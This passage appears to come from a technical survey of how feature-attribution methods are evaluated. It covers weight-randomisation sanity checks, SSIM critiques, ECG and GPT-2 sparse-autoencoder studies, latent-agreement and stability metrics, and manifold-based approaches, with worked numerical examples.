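After each step, Adebayo and colleagues compared the new map with the original using four measures. Two were Spearman's rank correlations, one for the scores and one for their absolute values. The third was SSIM, which measures how similar two images are patch by patch, and the fourth was the correlation between the edge directions in the two maps. When they compared gradient maps with random noise, all four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

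For the label test, a new network of the same design was trained on shuffled labels until it got more than 95% of them right. It could do this only by memorising the training images, and it did no better than guessing on new ones. If an attribution method produces the same maps for this network as for one trained on the true labels, those maps cannot explain how images relate to labels.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies guided backpropagation's scores by Grad-CAM's. The maps from these two methods hardly changed even when every weight was random. For one network that estimated children's ages from bone X-rays, guided backpropagation gave virtually the same map whether the weights were trained or random.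 An edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar pictures.

For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of the object stayed visible through many steps of randomisation, and the correlation between absolute scores stayed high, but the correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost at once. Multiplying by the input causes this. Suppose a picture has two black pixels with value 0 and four white pixels with value 1. At the white pixels, the gradients are 1, 1, −1, −1 before randomisation and 1, −1, 1, −1 afterwards. Gradient times input gives the black pixels zero both times. The two maps are identical in absolute value, but the correlation between their signed scores is 0, so the method passes the test only if the experimenter keeps the signs.

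### When the map should stay the same

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the task can also determine the result. Each image in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, contains only the digit, so a random network that responds to the image is responding to the digit. A correct map could therefore highlight the digit both before and after randomisation.

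In their terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both the images and what the trained network learns. They therefore average the change in the map over the tasks t that an image x might belong to:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big[S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big]\Pr(T=t\mid X=x)$$

Here S is the map, M_t is a network trained on task t and M′ is a random network. The same intact digit can be an input to the usual task of classifying digits, or to a task where half the images have had their bottom half removed and the network is trained to detect which ones. For a network trained on the first task, guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map as for a random network, but for one trained on the second, the map clearly differs from the random network's.

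They also joined pairs of photographs, such as one of an espresso and one of a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. The gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both photographs for a random network.

These results disprove the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the weights altogether, although Yona and Greenfeld show example maps without similarity scores. The results are less reassuring for someone who works with ordinary photographs of single objects. That person's network performs only one task, for which the map may still look the same whether or not the network has learned anything.

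### Noise can pass the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues compared the weight test with a perturbation test on three ImageNet classifiers in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2023). According to their 2022 preprint, the perturbation test replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches in each of 1,000 images with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation found the influential patches much better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients did. On the weight test, the gradient-based methods had done better than guided backpropagation.

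Part of the explanation lies in SSIM, which multiplies two terms. The second is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the scores in matching patches of the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, a covariance of 0.5 gives 0.50, while a covariance of 0 gives 0.005. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh random noise each time would have a covariance of about 0, so it would pass with nearly the best possible score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks vary so erratically that they resemble noise, and the test cannot separate this from sensitivity to the weights. SSIM also undermines one of the original passes. On Inception v3, it put Grad-CAM close to guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that failed.

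A second problem is that randomising from the last layer down leaves the earlier layers intact for most of the test. If the encoder's output doesn't depend on a pixel, neither does the network's, whatever the head's weights are, so a correct score for that pixel stays at zero. Features that the encoder represents strongly also tend to dominate the output of a random head. In the two-feature network at (1, 1), the hidden units are 1 and 10. If we draw both head weights from the same zero-centred normal distribution, x₂ contributes more than x₁ in absolute terms about 94% of the time. Q therefore resembles the correct scores for most versions of the network with a randomised head, even though it is wrong about the trained network.

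Skip connections preserve even more, because they carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful attribution map should not have changed much.

Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the perturbation test in this comparison has weaknesses of its own, and several of these researchers helped create layer-wise relevance propagation. But the argument about noise follows from the formula for SSIM and does not depend on which methods did well in the perturbation test.

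### Repairs to the weight test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, keep the basic idea and propose two fixes. One is to average each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, and to randomise from the first layer upwards. Gradient-based methods then did worse, as expected from the argument about noise, but the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore accounts for little of the difference between methods.

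The other repair does not compare the maps pixel by pixel. It randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

$$q=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here e is the original map, ê is the map after randomisation, and ξ is the entropy of a histogram of a map's scores. If three of four pixels share one bin and the fourth has its own, the entropy is 0.56. If randomisation spreads the four pixels over four bins, the entropy rises to 1.39 and q is 1.47. A method that returns noise both times gets a q of about 0, so it no longer does well on the test. But the repair assumes that randomising the network makes a correct map more complex, which need not be true if the network already relied on many pixels in different ways.

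### What a pass or a failure shows

A pass shows only that the scores depend on the weights, not that they are correct. For example, swapping the two scores that gradient times input gives for the two-feature network produces a method that returns (0, 1) at (1, 1), the same as Q. If randomisation changes the head weights to −0.5 and 0.3, the correct scores become (−0.5, 3) and the swapped ones (3, −0.5). Both methods have the same correlation between old and new scores and the same entropy, so the swapped method passes whenever the correct one does.

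If a method fails the randomisation test, its maps for the tested images cannot be used to determine whether the network has learned anything. This is a good reason not to use the method for debugging on such images. The maps may still be right about the trained network, because the trained and randomised networks may respond to the same pixels. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to detect whether randomisation has an effect, and not to rank methods by the size of the effect. This seems right, because noise can greatly increase that size.

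### Twelve methods on electrocardiograms

Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise*, tested 12 attribution methods on networks that diagnose heart conditions from electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They had 873,710 recordings from 192,257 patients, each reduced to one representative heartbeat. For each of nine diagnoses, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The average AUROC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. (AUROC is the probability that a network scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.)

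They ran the weight test on only one of the 90 networks, a detector of atrial fibrillation. Within three steps, the correlation with the original maps had fallen sharply for every method, at the same rate as the network's accuracy. It ended near zero for most methods, but for the gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation it fell more slowly and did not quite reach that level.

Arends and colleagues conclude that those three methods do not depend fully on the learned weights. But when they ran a version of ROAD on the highest-scoring 30% of each recording, SmoothGrad did best, lowering the AUROC to about 0.50, compared with 0.65 for the gradient, about 0.75 for most other methods and 0.92 for Grad-CAM. The remaining similarity may come from the shape of the heartbeat rather than a fault in the methods. A heartbeat has a few steep deflections, and a random network may also respond most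 strongly there, as Yona and Greenfeld suggested for digits.

The team also compared each method's maps across the ten networks for the same diagnosis. The average correlation ranged from 0.29 for Guided Grad-CAM to 0.82 for SmoothGrad, with most methods between 0.41 and 0.65. The team argues from implementation invariance that these maps should have been alike, but that principle only covers networks with identical outputs. Accurate networks may not have identical outputs, and they can rely on different parts of a heartbeat. Low consistency therefore does not show that a map is wrong about its own network, though it is a problem for anyone hoping to learn about the heart from one network's map.

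### Agreement between methods

Different attribution methods often give contradictory explanations of the same prediction, and users have no established way to choose between them. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in 2022. For example, correlations between the ECG maps from different families of methods were uniformly low, and even among methods that compare the input with a baseline, they ranged from 0.34 to 0.96.

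Attribution methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Occlusion and the Shapley value, for example, give different scores for AND because they measure different things. If users do not decide what they want to measure before picking a method, the scores they get depend on an arbitrary choice.

Agreement between attribution methods is good evidence for a result only if their errors are independent, and many methods share a baseline, a gradient or a stand-in model. In the ECG study, Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy inputs had a correlation of 0.96 with GradientSHAP, a version of SHAP that also averages gradients. The four methods that best identified influential points included neither of these two, but did include DeepLiftSHAP, which agreed least with the other baseline methods.

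In the two-feature network, attribution methods can agree perfectly and all be wrong. Suppose again that half the inputs are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1), and that we fit a linear probe to predict y from the hidden units. Both 1 × h₁ and 0.1 × h₂ predict y exactly, but a fit that penalises large weights will choose 0.1 × h₂. At (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input then all give h₂ a score of 1 and h₁ a score of 0. These scores are right about the probe but wrong about the network, where setting h₂ to zero leaves the output at 1 and setting h₁ to zero lowers it to 0.

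### SHAP on the features of a sparse autoencoder

The same methods can score a network's internal features instead of its inputs. Single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers use a sparse autoencoder to break the activations of a hidden layer into parts that are easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns to rewrite an activation vector z as a sum of a few directions from a large collection:

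$$z\approx b+\sum_i a_i d_i$$

The autoencoder's encoder computes the numbers aᵢ, most of which are zero. Its decoder rebuilds z by adding the directions dᵢ, each multiplied by aᵢ, to a constant vector b. Each direction is a feature, and aᵢ is its activation. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, but this does not show how the feature affects the model's output.

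Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, checked attributions for autoencoder features by changing the features directly. They used GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with an autoencoder that has 32,768 features at layer 7. They trained two probes to tell positive film-review sentences from negative ones, using the feature activations at the last word or word fragment. The linear probe classified 76.1% of sentences correctly, and the small neural network 73.5%. The main comparison covered the 116 features with a non-zero weight in the linear probe that were active in at least 5% of sentences.

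The researchers scored each feature's contribution to a probe's output with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input (measured from a baseline), averaging over 2,000 sentences. They also used the probe's raw weights as scores. As the reference, they edited one feature at a time and ran the rest of GPT-2 from the edited layer. Ablation sets the feature's activation aᵢ to zero, and steering adds an amount scaled to the feature's usual activation. They measured the effect as the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word, compared with a run in which the autoencoder rebuilt the layer without any edit.

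The table gives Spearman correlations between the scores and the effects of steering at the last position. The first column of correlations compares absolute scores with the size of the effect, and the second compares signed scores with the direction of the effect.

| Probe | Scores | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | 0.256* | −0.054 |
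| Linear | Raw weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Neural network | Gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Neural network | Size of first-layer weights | −0.011 | – |

Running many tests produces some strong correlations by chance, so Xie and Al-Moubayed corrected for the number of tests. Four of the eleven correlations, marked with an asterisk, remained significant after the correction. Only one of these was a correlation with direction, the one for the linear probe's raw weights. When the researchers steered at every position in the sentence, none of the results for the neural network remained significant. None of the 150 tests in a separate run with ten random draws of 20 features was significant after correction either, but 20 features are too few to detect a modest correlation reliably.

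The three attribution methods agreed with one another much more closely than with the effects. For the neural network, their absolute scores correlated at 0.80 for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, 0.62 for Integrated Gradients and SHAP, and 0.42 for SHAP and gradient times input. For the linear probe, the three methods are algebraically identical, so their perfect agreement was guaranteed.

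Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is no evidence of causal faithfulness. The conclusion is sound, but their results are weaker evidence about the faithfulness of SHAP itself, because the attributions explain a probe while the effects are measured in GPT-2. They chose this design deliberately, to learn about the language model. However, a probe can rely on features that GPT-2 does not use when it chooses between "wonderful" and "awful", and even a perfect explanation of the probe would then match the effects in GPT-2 poorly.

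The averaging creates another problem for the direction scores. With the linear probe, a feature's average score is its weight times the difference between its mean activation in the 2,000 sentences and its mean in 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples of the same reviews, so this difference is mostly sampling error. If the weight is 2 and the two means are 0.48 and 0.50, the score is −0.04. Another background sample with a mean of 0.46 would make it +0.04. We should therefore expect such scores to have a correlation near zero with the direction of the effect, however good the method is. All three methods also use the same background sentences, so they share this sampling error.

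This probably also explains much of the advantage that Xie and Al-Moubayed found for scores from individual sentences. Among the features active in a sentence, SHAP scores for that sentence had an average correlation of 0.144 with the direction of ablation effects for the linear probe, compared with −0.311 for the averaged scores. For the neural network, the figures were 0.094 and −0.438. The individual scores were better, but still weak. For the size of the effect, the averaged scores did better among active features, slightly for the linear probe and clearly for the neural network. When inactive features were included, the individual scores did far better (0.414 compared with −0.269 for the linear probe), but mainly because the averaged scores rank some features highly that are inactive in a given sentence, and ablating an inactive feature does nothing.

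The last experiment used 100 pairs of sentences for each of two edits: deleting the only emotional word in a sentence, and adding a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. GPT-2's preference between the two test words moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions and 70% of the additions. The researchers then tested whether SHAP gave higher scores to features whose activation had changed than to randomly chosen ones. The AUROC was 0.792 for additions but 0.520, close to chance, for deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect. Ablating features in the shortened sentence cannot test this explanation, because a feature that the deletion switched off is already at zero.

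## How agreement between attributions and latent geometry is measured

Xie and Al-Moubayed edited a hidden layer of GPT-2 and reran the rest of the model for each feature they checked. Measures of latent agreement also use a hidden layer, but most only read it. These measures assume that if a network represents two inputs in nearly the same way, their attributions should also be nearly the same. Checking this requires no ground truth and usually no altered inputs, which avoids the problem of off-distribution inputs.

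### From similar inputs to similar representations

In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed a simpler version of this idea, which compares inputs instead of latent representations. They argued that similar inputs should have similar explanations, and scored attribution methods by how much the attributions change when the input changes slightly. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, objected that a network can process two similar inputs very differently. They trained a small network to separate points on two circles, then added noise to some of them. The network's predictions stayed the same, but some of the latent representations moved far from the originals and ended up close to those of the other class. A faithful attribution should probably change too when this happens, but a test based only on inputs would penalise it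 for this.

Comparing outputs has a similar weakness, because a network can give two inputs the same label for different reasons. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues therefore compared activations in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020), expecting them to reveal more of the reasoning than the label. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a model's internal representations are related to its behaviour. All measures of latent agreement depend on this relation, although the head may ignore part of what the encoder represents.

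These measures require a choice of hidden layer and distance metric. In the two-feature network, x₂ dominates the Euclidean distances because of its larger weight. Dividing each hidden unit by its range would make x₁ and x₂ count equally. Neither the Euclidean nor the rescaled distance accounts for how much the head relies on each unit.

### Correlating distances

The most direct approach is to check whether pairs of inputs that are far apart in the latent space also have very different attributions. Let zᵢ be the latent representation of input i and φᵢ its attribution. For every pair of inputs, compute

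$$D^{z}_{ij}=\|z_i-z_j\|,\qquad D^{\phi}_{ij}=\|\phi_i-\phi_j\|$$

The score is Spearman's rank correlation between the two lists of distances. Suppose the three pairs formed by three inputs have latent distances of 1, 4 and 5. If their attribution distances are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the order is the same and the correlation is 1. If the first two attribution distances are swapped, the correlation falls to 0.5. Neuroscientists use the same procedure, known as representational similarity analysis, to compare patterns of brain activity with models of the brain.

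A thousand inputs give 499,500 pairs, but these are not independent observations, because each input appears in 999 of them. An ordinary significance test would therefore make a weak correlation look far more certain than it is. A better check is to shuffle the attributions among the inputs many times and count how often the shuffled data give a correlation at least as high as the original one.

Atanasova and colleagues call their version dataset consistency. For each pair of texts, they average the absolute differences in activations over layers and units, then correlate these averages with the absolute differences in attribution scores. They tested it on convolutional networks, LSTMs and the language model BERT. The three tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and classifying the sentiment of tweets. The attribution methods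 were the gradient, gradient times input, guided backpropagation, occlusion, LIME and a sampled version of the Shapley value.

Only LIME and the gradient-based methods showed correlations, and these were low to moderate. The gradient-based results also depended on how each word's gradient was reduced to a single score. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list. Taking the Euclidean norm of this list gave higher consistency than taking the mean. For the list (3, −3), the norm is 4.24 and the mean is 0. The norm preserves the gradient's size but loses its sign, so it cannot show whether a word counted for or against the answer.

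Attributions for different texts are also hard to compare because the words do not line up. Suppose the scores for "great film" are 0.9 and 0.1, and those for "a great film" are 0, 0.9 and 0.1. The explanation is the same, but position by position the scores differ by 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Matching identical words works in this example, but not for two texts that use different words. Tables of data do not have this problem because each column means the same thing in every row.

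### Comparing copies of a network

One can also keep the input fixed and compare networks. Atanasova and colleagues trained five networks of each design from different random starting points and added five with random weights. For two networks M and M′, a measure they call rationale consistency correlates the following distances across all inputs:

$$D^{z}_i=\|z_M(x_i)-z_{M'}(x_i)\|,\qquad D^{\phi}_i=\|\phi_M(x_i)-\phi_{M'}(x_i)\|$$

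If two networks process an input in similar ways, their attributions for it should be similar. The texts no longer have to be aligned, because both networks receive the same words. No method was best in every case. LIME and the gradient-based methods often scored high, while occlusion was best for the LSTM on all three tasks.

But hidden units in the same position may not correspond across networks. If we swap h₁ and h₂ in the two-feature network, together with their weights, the new network works in the same way. Its latent representation of (1, 1) is (10, 1) instead of (1, 10), so each unit differs by 9. Networks trained from different starting points can also differ in this unimportant way. The problem should be smaller for the trained copies of BERT, which all start from the same pretrained weights. Correlating distances computed within each network would avoid the problem, because it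 never subtracts one network's activations from another's.

The networks with random weights were included to provide pairs of networks that process inputs very differently. Combining all the pairs in a single correlation can let a method score well just because its attributions differ between trained and random networks. The result would then largely repeat the weight randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues.

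Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI*, use attention weights instead of activations. They average the weights over a model's L layers,

$$\bar A(M,x)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}A_l(M,x)$$

and measure how far these averages differ between two copies of the model. Attention weights belong to positions in the text, not to hidden units, so the order of the units no longer matters. Mersha and colleagues compared five methods on film reviews and tweets, using five language models of different sizes. These are the correlations for TinyBERT, the smallest, and XLM-R, one of the larger models:

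| Method | Reviews, TinyBERT | Reviews, XLM-R | Tweets, TinyBERT | Tweets, XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.967 | 0.984 | 0.757 | 0.923 |
| SHAP | 0.900 | 0.957 | 0.832 | 0.900 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.942 | 0.980 | 0.856 | 0.960 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.880 | 0.950 | 0.748 | 0.836 |
| Attention visualisation | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |

Attention visualisation uses attention weights as the attribution scores, so both lists of distances measure nearly the same thing and a near-perfect result is almost guaranteed. Mersha and colleagues recommend the method where stability and reliability matter most, but this score does not support that advice. On another of their measures, which compares the scores for one class with those for another, attention visualisation was by far the worst method on every model.

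The other correlations are also surprisingly high, and differences in text length could explain part of this. Attention weights add up to 1, so they tend to be smaller in longer texts. If two networks give the words of a two-word text the weights (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), the Euclidean distance between them is 0.28. For a four-word text with weights (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3), it is 0.20. Random attribution scores scaled to add up to 1 would shrink in the same way, so the two lists of distances would be correlated even though the scores were meaningless. Cosine distance would avoid the problem in this example, and Mersha and colleagues name both distances as options. Film reviews vary more in length than tweets do, and the four methods other than attention visualisation all scored higher on reviews, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. Random scores would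 have been a useful control, which Atanasova and colleagues included but Mersha and colleagues did not.

### Comparing neighbours

A correlation over all pairs gives most of its weight to inputs that are not very similar. If the idea is only that inputs the network represents alike should have similar attributions, we can ignore distant pairs and compare each input's nearest neighbours. Let Nₖᶻ(i) be the k inputs closest to input i in the latent space, and Nₖᵠ(i) the k inputs with the closest attributions. The average overlap is

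$$\mathrm{Overlap}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|N_k^{z}(i)\cap N_k^{\varphi}(i)|}{k}$$

If an input's three nearest neighbours are a, b and c in the latent space and a, c and d among the attributions, its overlap is 2/3. With 1,000 inputs and k = 10 neighbours, random neighbours would overlap by about 1% on average, so an overlap of 10% would be well above chance. A small k limits the test to the closest inputs but makes the result more sensitive to noise. If some attributions are equal, the comparison needs a rule for breaking ties.

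Xuan, Ono and colleagues (2024), in *AttributionScanner*, used a related check while building a tool that finds groups of images on which a classifier behaves in the same way. One of their test cases was a classifier of hair colour, which might rely on the background or the face instead of the hair. Grouping images by their latent representations alone can miss this, so they weight the representation by a Grad-CAM map. Let Fᵢⱼ be the list of activations at cell (i, j) of the last convolutional layer, and Wᵢⱼ the map's weight for that cell, scaled so that all the weights add up to 1. The weighted representation is

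$$F_W=\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}F_{ij}$$

Suppose a picture has two cells, one showing a bird with activations (1, 0) and one showing water with activations (0, 1). Their plain average is (0.5, 0.5), whichever cell the classifier relied on. If Grad-CAM gives the bird a weight of 0.9 and the water 0.1, the weighted representation is (0.9, 0.1). If the weights are swapped, it is (0.1, 0.9), so the tool can put the two cases in different groups.

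To check their new space, Xuan and colleagues took each image's 10 nearest neighbours and measured how similar their activations and attribution maps were. They compared the maps with a score based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one map has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. The average similarity was 0.8987 for activations and 1.0659 for attribution maps. Since the second figure is above 1, it is evidently not on a scale from 0 to 1 and is useful only for comparison with the original latent space. Xuan and colleagues report that the attribution maps were much more similar in the new space than in the original, while the activations were about as similar as before.

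This improvement partly follows from the method, because Grad-CAM maps helped create the space in which the neighbours' maps were then compared. The more relevant result here is that neighbours in the original latent space did not have similar Grad-CAM maps, in a small visual check that started from three randomly chosen images. Xuan and colleagues took this as a reason to change the space, whereas someone using latent agreement to test attribution methods would take it as evidence against Grad-CAM.

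Two pictures with the same latent representation can have different attribution maps even when both maps are correct. Averaging activations over the whole picture discards an object's position, so a dog on the left and the same dog on the right can have the same average representation. Correct maps would highlight the left of one picture and the right of the other, and a pixel-by-pixel comparison would find no similarity. The Wasserstein distance treats a small shift as a small difference, but it still treats a move across the whole picture as a large one. Using an earlier layer that preserves position would change which pictures are latent neighbours, and might give the same attribution method a much better score.

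### Relative representation stability

Agarwal and colleagues kept Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's procedure of adding noise to an input but changed what they divide by. The original score is the largest value of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over noisy copies x′ that stay close to x and get the same predicted label. Relative representation stability divides the proportional change in the attribution by the proportional change in the latent representation z:

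$$\mathrm{RRS}(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|_p}{\max\left(\left\|\dfrac{z(x)-z(x')}{z(x)}\right\|_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

The divisions inside the norms apply separately to each feature or hidden unit, and the small constant ε_min prevents division by zero when the representation does not change. Despite the name, a high score means the attribution is unstable. Relative input stability is a similar score that divides by the proportional change in the input, and relative output stability divides by the change in the network's raw outputs.

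Suppose noise changes an input by 1%, its latent representation by 50% and its attribution by 50%. Relative input stability is 50, which makes the attribution look very unstable. Relative representation stability is 1, because the attribution changed by the same proportion as the representation. Unlike a correlation, the ratio does not penalise an attribution for changing too little, so a method that returned the same scores for every input would get 0, the best possible score.

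The noise in this measure alters the inputs, though much less than blanking out features does. The type of change can still affect the result. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes a study by Pawlicki in which shuffling feature values affected the stability of SHAP more than inserting medians or adding Gaussian noise did.

Proportional changes are also unreliable when a value starts at 0. At (1, 1) in the two-feature network, the correct attribution is (1, 0), so the proportional change in its second score is 0/0. ε_min does not prevent this, because it only keeps the denominator of the whole ratio from being zero. Adding a constant to the score avoids dividing by zero but makes the result depend on the constant. With a constant of 0.001, a score that rises from 0 to 0.01 has changed by 1,000%. ReLU units are often exactly 0 too, and when the noise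 switches one on, the proportional change in the representation becomes huge and the attribution looks more stable.

Agarwal and colleagues also relate the three scores mathematically. Ignoring the conversion to proportions, we can write the change in attribution per unit of change in the input as a product:

$$\frac{\|\Delta\phi\|}{\|\Delta x\|}=\frac{\|\Delta\phi\|}{\|\Delta z\|}\cdot\frac{\|\Delta z\|}{\|\Delta x\|}$$

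If the representation never changes by more than L₁ times the change in the input, the last factor is at most L₁. Relative input stability is then at most a constant times L₁ times relative representation stability. A similar argument gives an upper bound on relative representation stability in terms of relative output stability. In the experiments, the upper bound on relative input stability was on average 233% higher than the measured value, or more than three times as high, though Agarwal and colleagues call it tight.

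Their experiments covered three tabular datasets: 1,000 bank clients with good or bad credit, 18,876 defendants released on bail, and 48,842 adults with incomes above or below $50,000. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression and a neural network, chose 100 test cases and made 50 noisy copies of each. They compared the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and SHAP, with random scores as a control. SmoothGrad was the most stable on the scores based on representations and outputs, by an average of 12.7%.

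SmoothGrad had an advantage here because it averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Two very similar inputs have almost the same noisy copies, so their averages are almost the same whether or not the scores are correct. The experiments also give only limited support to the motivation for the new measure. Median relative input stability was lower than median relative representation stability for all methods combined, which suggests that the noise often changed the inputs by a larger proportion than the representations. The case that Agarwal and colleagues illustrated with circles, where a small change in the input causes a large change in the representation, may therefore not have been typical of these datasets.

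Some sources treat this as a measure of continuity or stability rather than faithfulness. The German research centre DFKI's catalogue of evaluation metrics lists it under "neighborhood continuity", along with other measures of whether similar cases have similar explanations, and gives user trust as the reason for wanting this property. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* discusses the relative scores as measures of stability and proposes comparing distributions of attributions instead.

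### Generalised Explanation Faithfulness

The measures so far assume that distance can be computed by subtraction. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions* that evaluations commonly overlook the learned geometry of the model and of the explanations, and the non-linear mapping between spaces. They propose Generalised Explanation Faithfulness (GEF), which assesses how well an explanation aligns with the model by comparing how the two are distorted.

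Straight-line distances can be misleading when a mapping is non-linear. Suppose that increasing one input feature moves the latent representation around a circle of radius 1. After half a turn, the representation has travelled 3.14 but is only 2 away from its starting point. After a full turn it has travelled 6.28, and the straight-line distance is 0. Differential geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces, can measure the length of the route instead. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the latent representation with respect to the input, and γ(t) is a path through the input space, the length of the corresponding latent path is

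$$\int_0^1\big\|J(\gamma(t))\,\gamma'(t)\big\|\,dt$$

For the two-feature network with positive inputs, J has 1 and 10 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so moving both features from 0 to 1 gives a length of √(1² + 10²), or about 10.05. The straight-line distance is the same because the mapping is linear for positive inputs. The two can differ greatly in deeper networks.

GEF combines this branch of mathematics with existing perturbation-based evaluations. It is therefore a hybrid of latent agreement and perturbation testing, rather than a correlation between two sets of distances measured on unaltered inputs. According to the University of Potsdam's *Explaining4.0*, the final report of the project that produced it, GEF corrects for simplifying assumptions in earlier evaluations, such as treating a model as linear or the effect of a perturbation as constant. The project also developed Fast-GEF,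 a more efficient version.

GEF needs no threshold, such as the number of top-ranked words to remove, and it works for images, text and tables. Hedström and colleagues used it to compare very different kinds of explanation: local linear approximations, pictures that visualise a network's features, explanations written by language models, and sparse autoencoders. This breadth is useful, but it makes the scores harder to interpret. No natural distance measure applies to both a written explanation and a list of pixel scores, so any comparison depends on how researchers convert each into a form GEF can use.

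### Alignment with the data manifold

The data manifold is easy to confuse with the latent geometry of the network under test. Most possible arrangements of pixels look like noise, and natural photographs seem to lie close to a much smaller surface within the space of all images, which is the data manifold. Its shape depends on the data and not on the network. Researchers usually estimate it with a separate generative model, which has its own latent space, so "latent geometry" can refer to either model.

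Bordt (2023), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient Based Explanations*, ties alignment with this manifold to how sensible attributions look to people. At any point on a smooth surface, the directions that stay on the surface to a first approximation form the tangent space. Alignment can then be the share of the attribution's length that lies in those directions. If P is the projection onto the tangent space,

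$$\mathrm{Alignment}=\frac{\|P\phi\|}{\|\phi\|}$$

Suppose all inputs to the two-feature network lie on the line x₁ = x₂. At (1, 1), the correct attribution (1, 0) and the wrong attribution (0, 1) both have an alignment of 0.71. The attribution (0.5, 0.5) has an alignment of 1 because it points along the line. These alignments would be the same if the network used x₂ instead of x₁. High alignment may explain why a heat map looks like part of a real object, but this resemblance is only evidence of plausibility.

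Bordt also describes a proposal by Srinivas and colleagues that does involve the network. A classifier's score f_c(x) for class c implicitly defines a probability density over images, proportional to exp(f_c(x)), provided that the total is finite. The gradient of the score is then the direction in which the log of that density rises fastest:

$$\nabla_x \log p(x\mid c)=\nabla_x f_c(x)$$

Srinivas and colleagues suggested that gradients are easier to interpret when this implicit density resembles the true density of images in the class. The gradient then points towards more typical examples. But adding the same function of x to every class score changes all the gradients without changing the softmax probabilities. So two classifiers with identical probabilities can have gradient maps that differ greatly in how sensible they look.

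Other researchers build the manifold into the attribution method itself. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) applies the geometry of curved spaces to path methods, with the aim of reducing visual noise and resisting attacks that change the attribution. The path from baseline to input follows the estimated manifold instead of a straight line, so it avoids images unlike the data. Completeness still holds, but the individual scores can change. For AND, with f = x₁x₂, the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives (0.5, 0.5). If the data lie on the curve x₂ = x₁², the path (t, t²) gives

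$$\phi_1=\int_0^1 t^2\,dt=\tfrac13,\qquad \phi_2=\int_0^1 t\cdot 2t\,dt=\tfrac23$$

The network and both endpoints are the same, so the difference comes only from the data. Whether the change is an improvement depends on whether one wants to follow the function through realistic inputs or along a fixed comparison. With a real dataset, the curve has to come from the generative model, whose errors can change the attribution even when the classifier's gradients are exact.

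## Why agreement with latent geometry does not establish faithfulness

The two-feature network is small enough for us to work out latent agreement by hand. Its encoder gives h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = 10x₂, and its output is h₁, so P = (x₁, 0) is correct and Q = (0, x₂) is wrong. The four inputs make six pairs, with these Euclidean distances:

| Pair of inputs | Latent distance | Distance under P | Distance under Q |
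|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0) and (0, 1) | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 10.05 | 1 | 1 |
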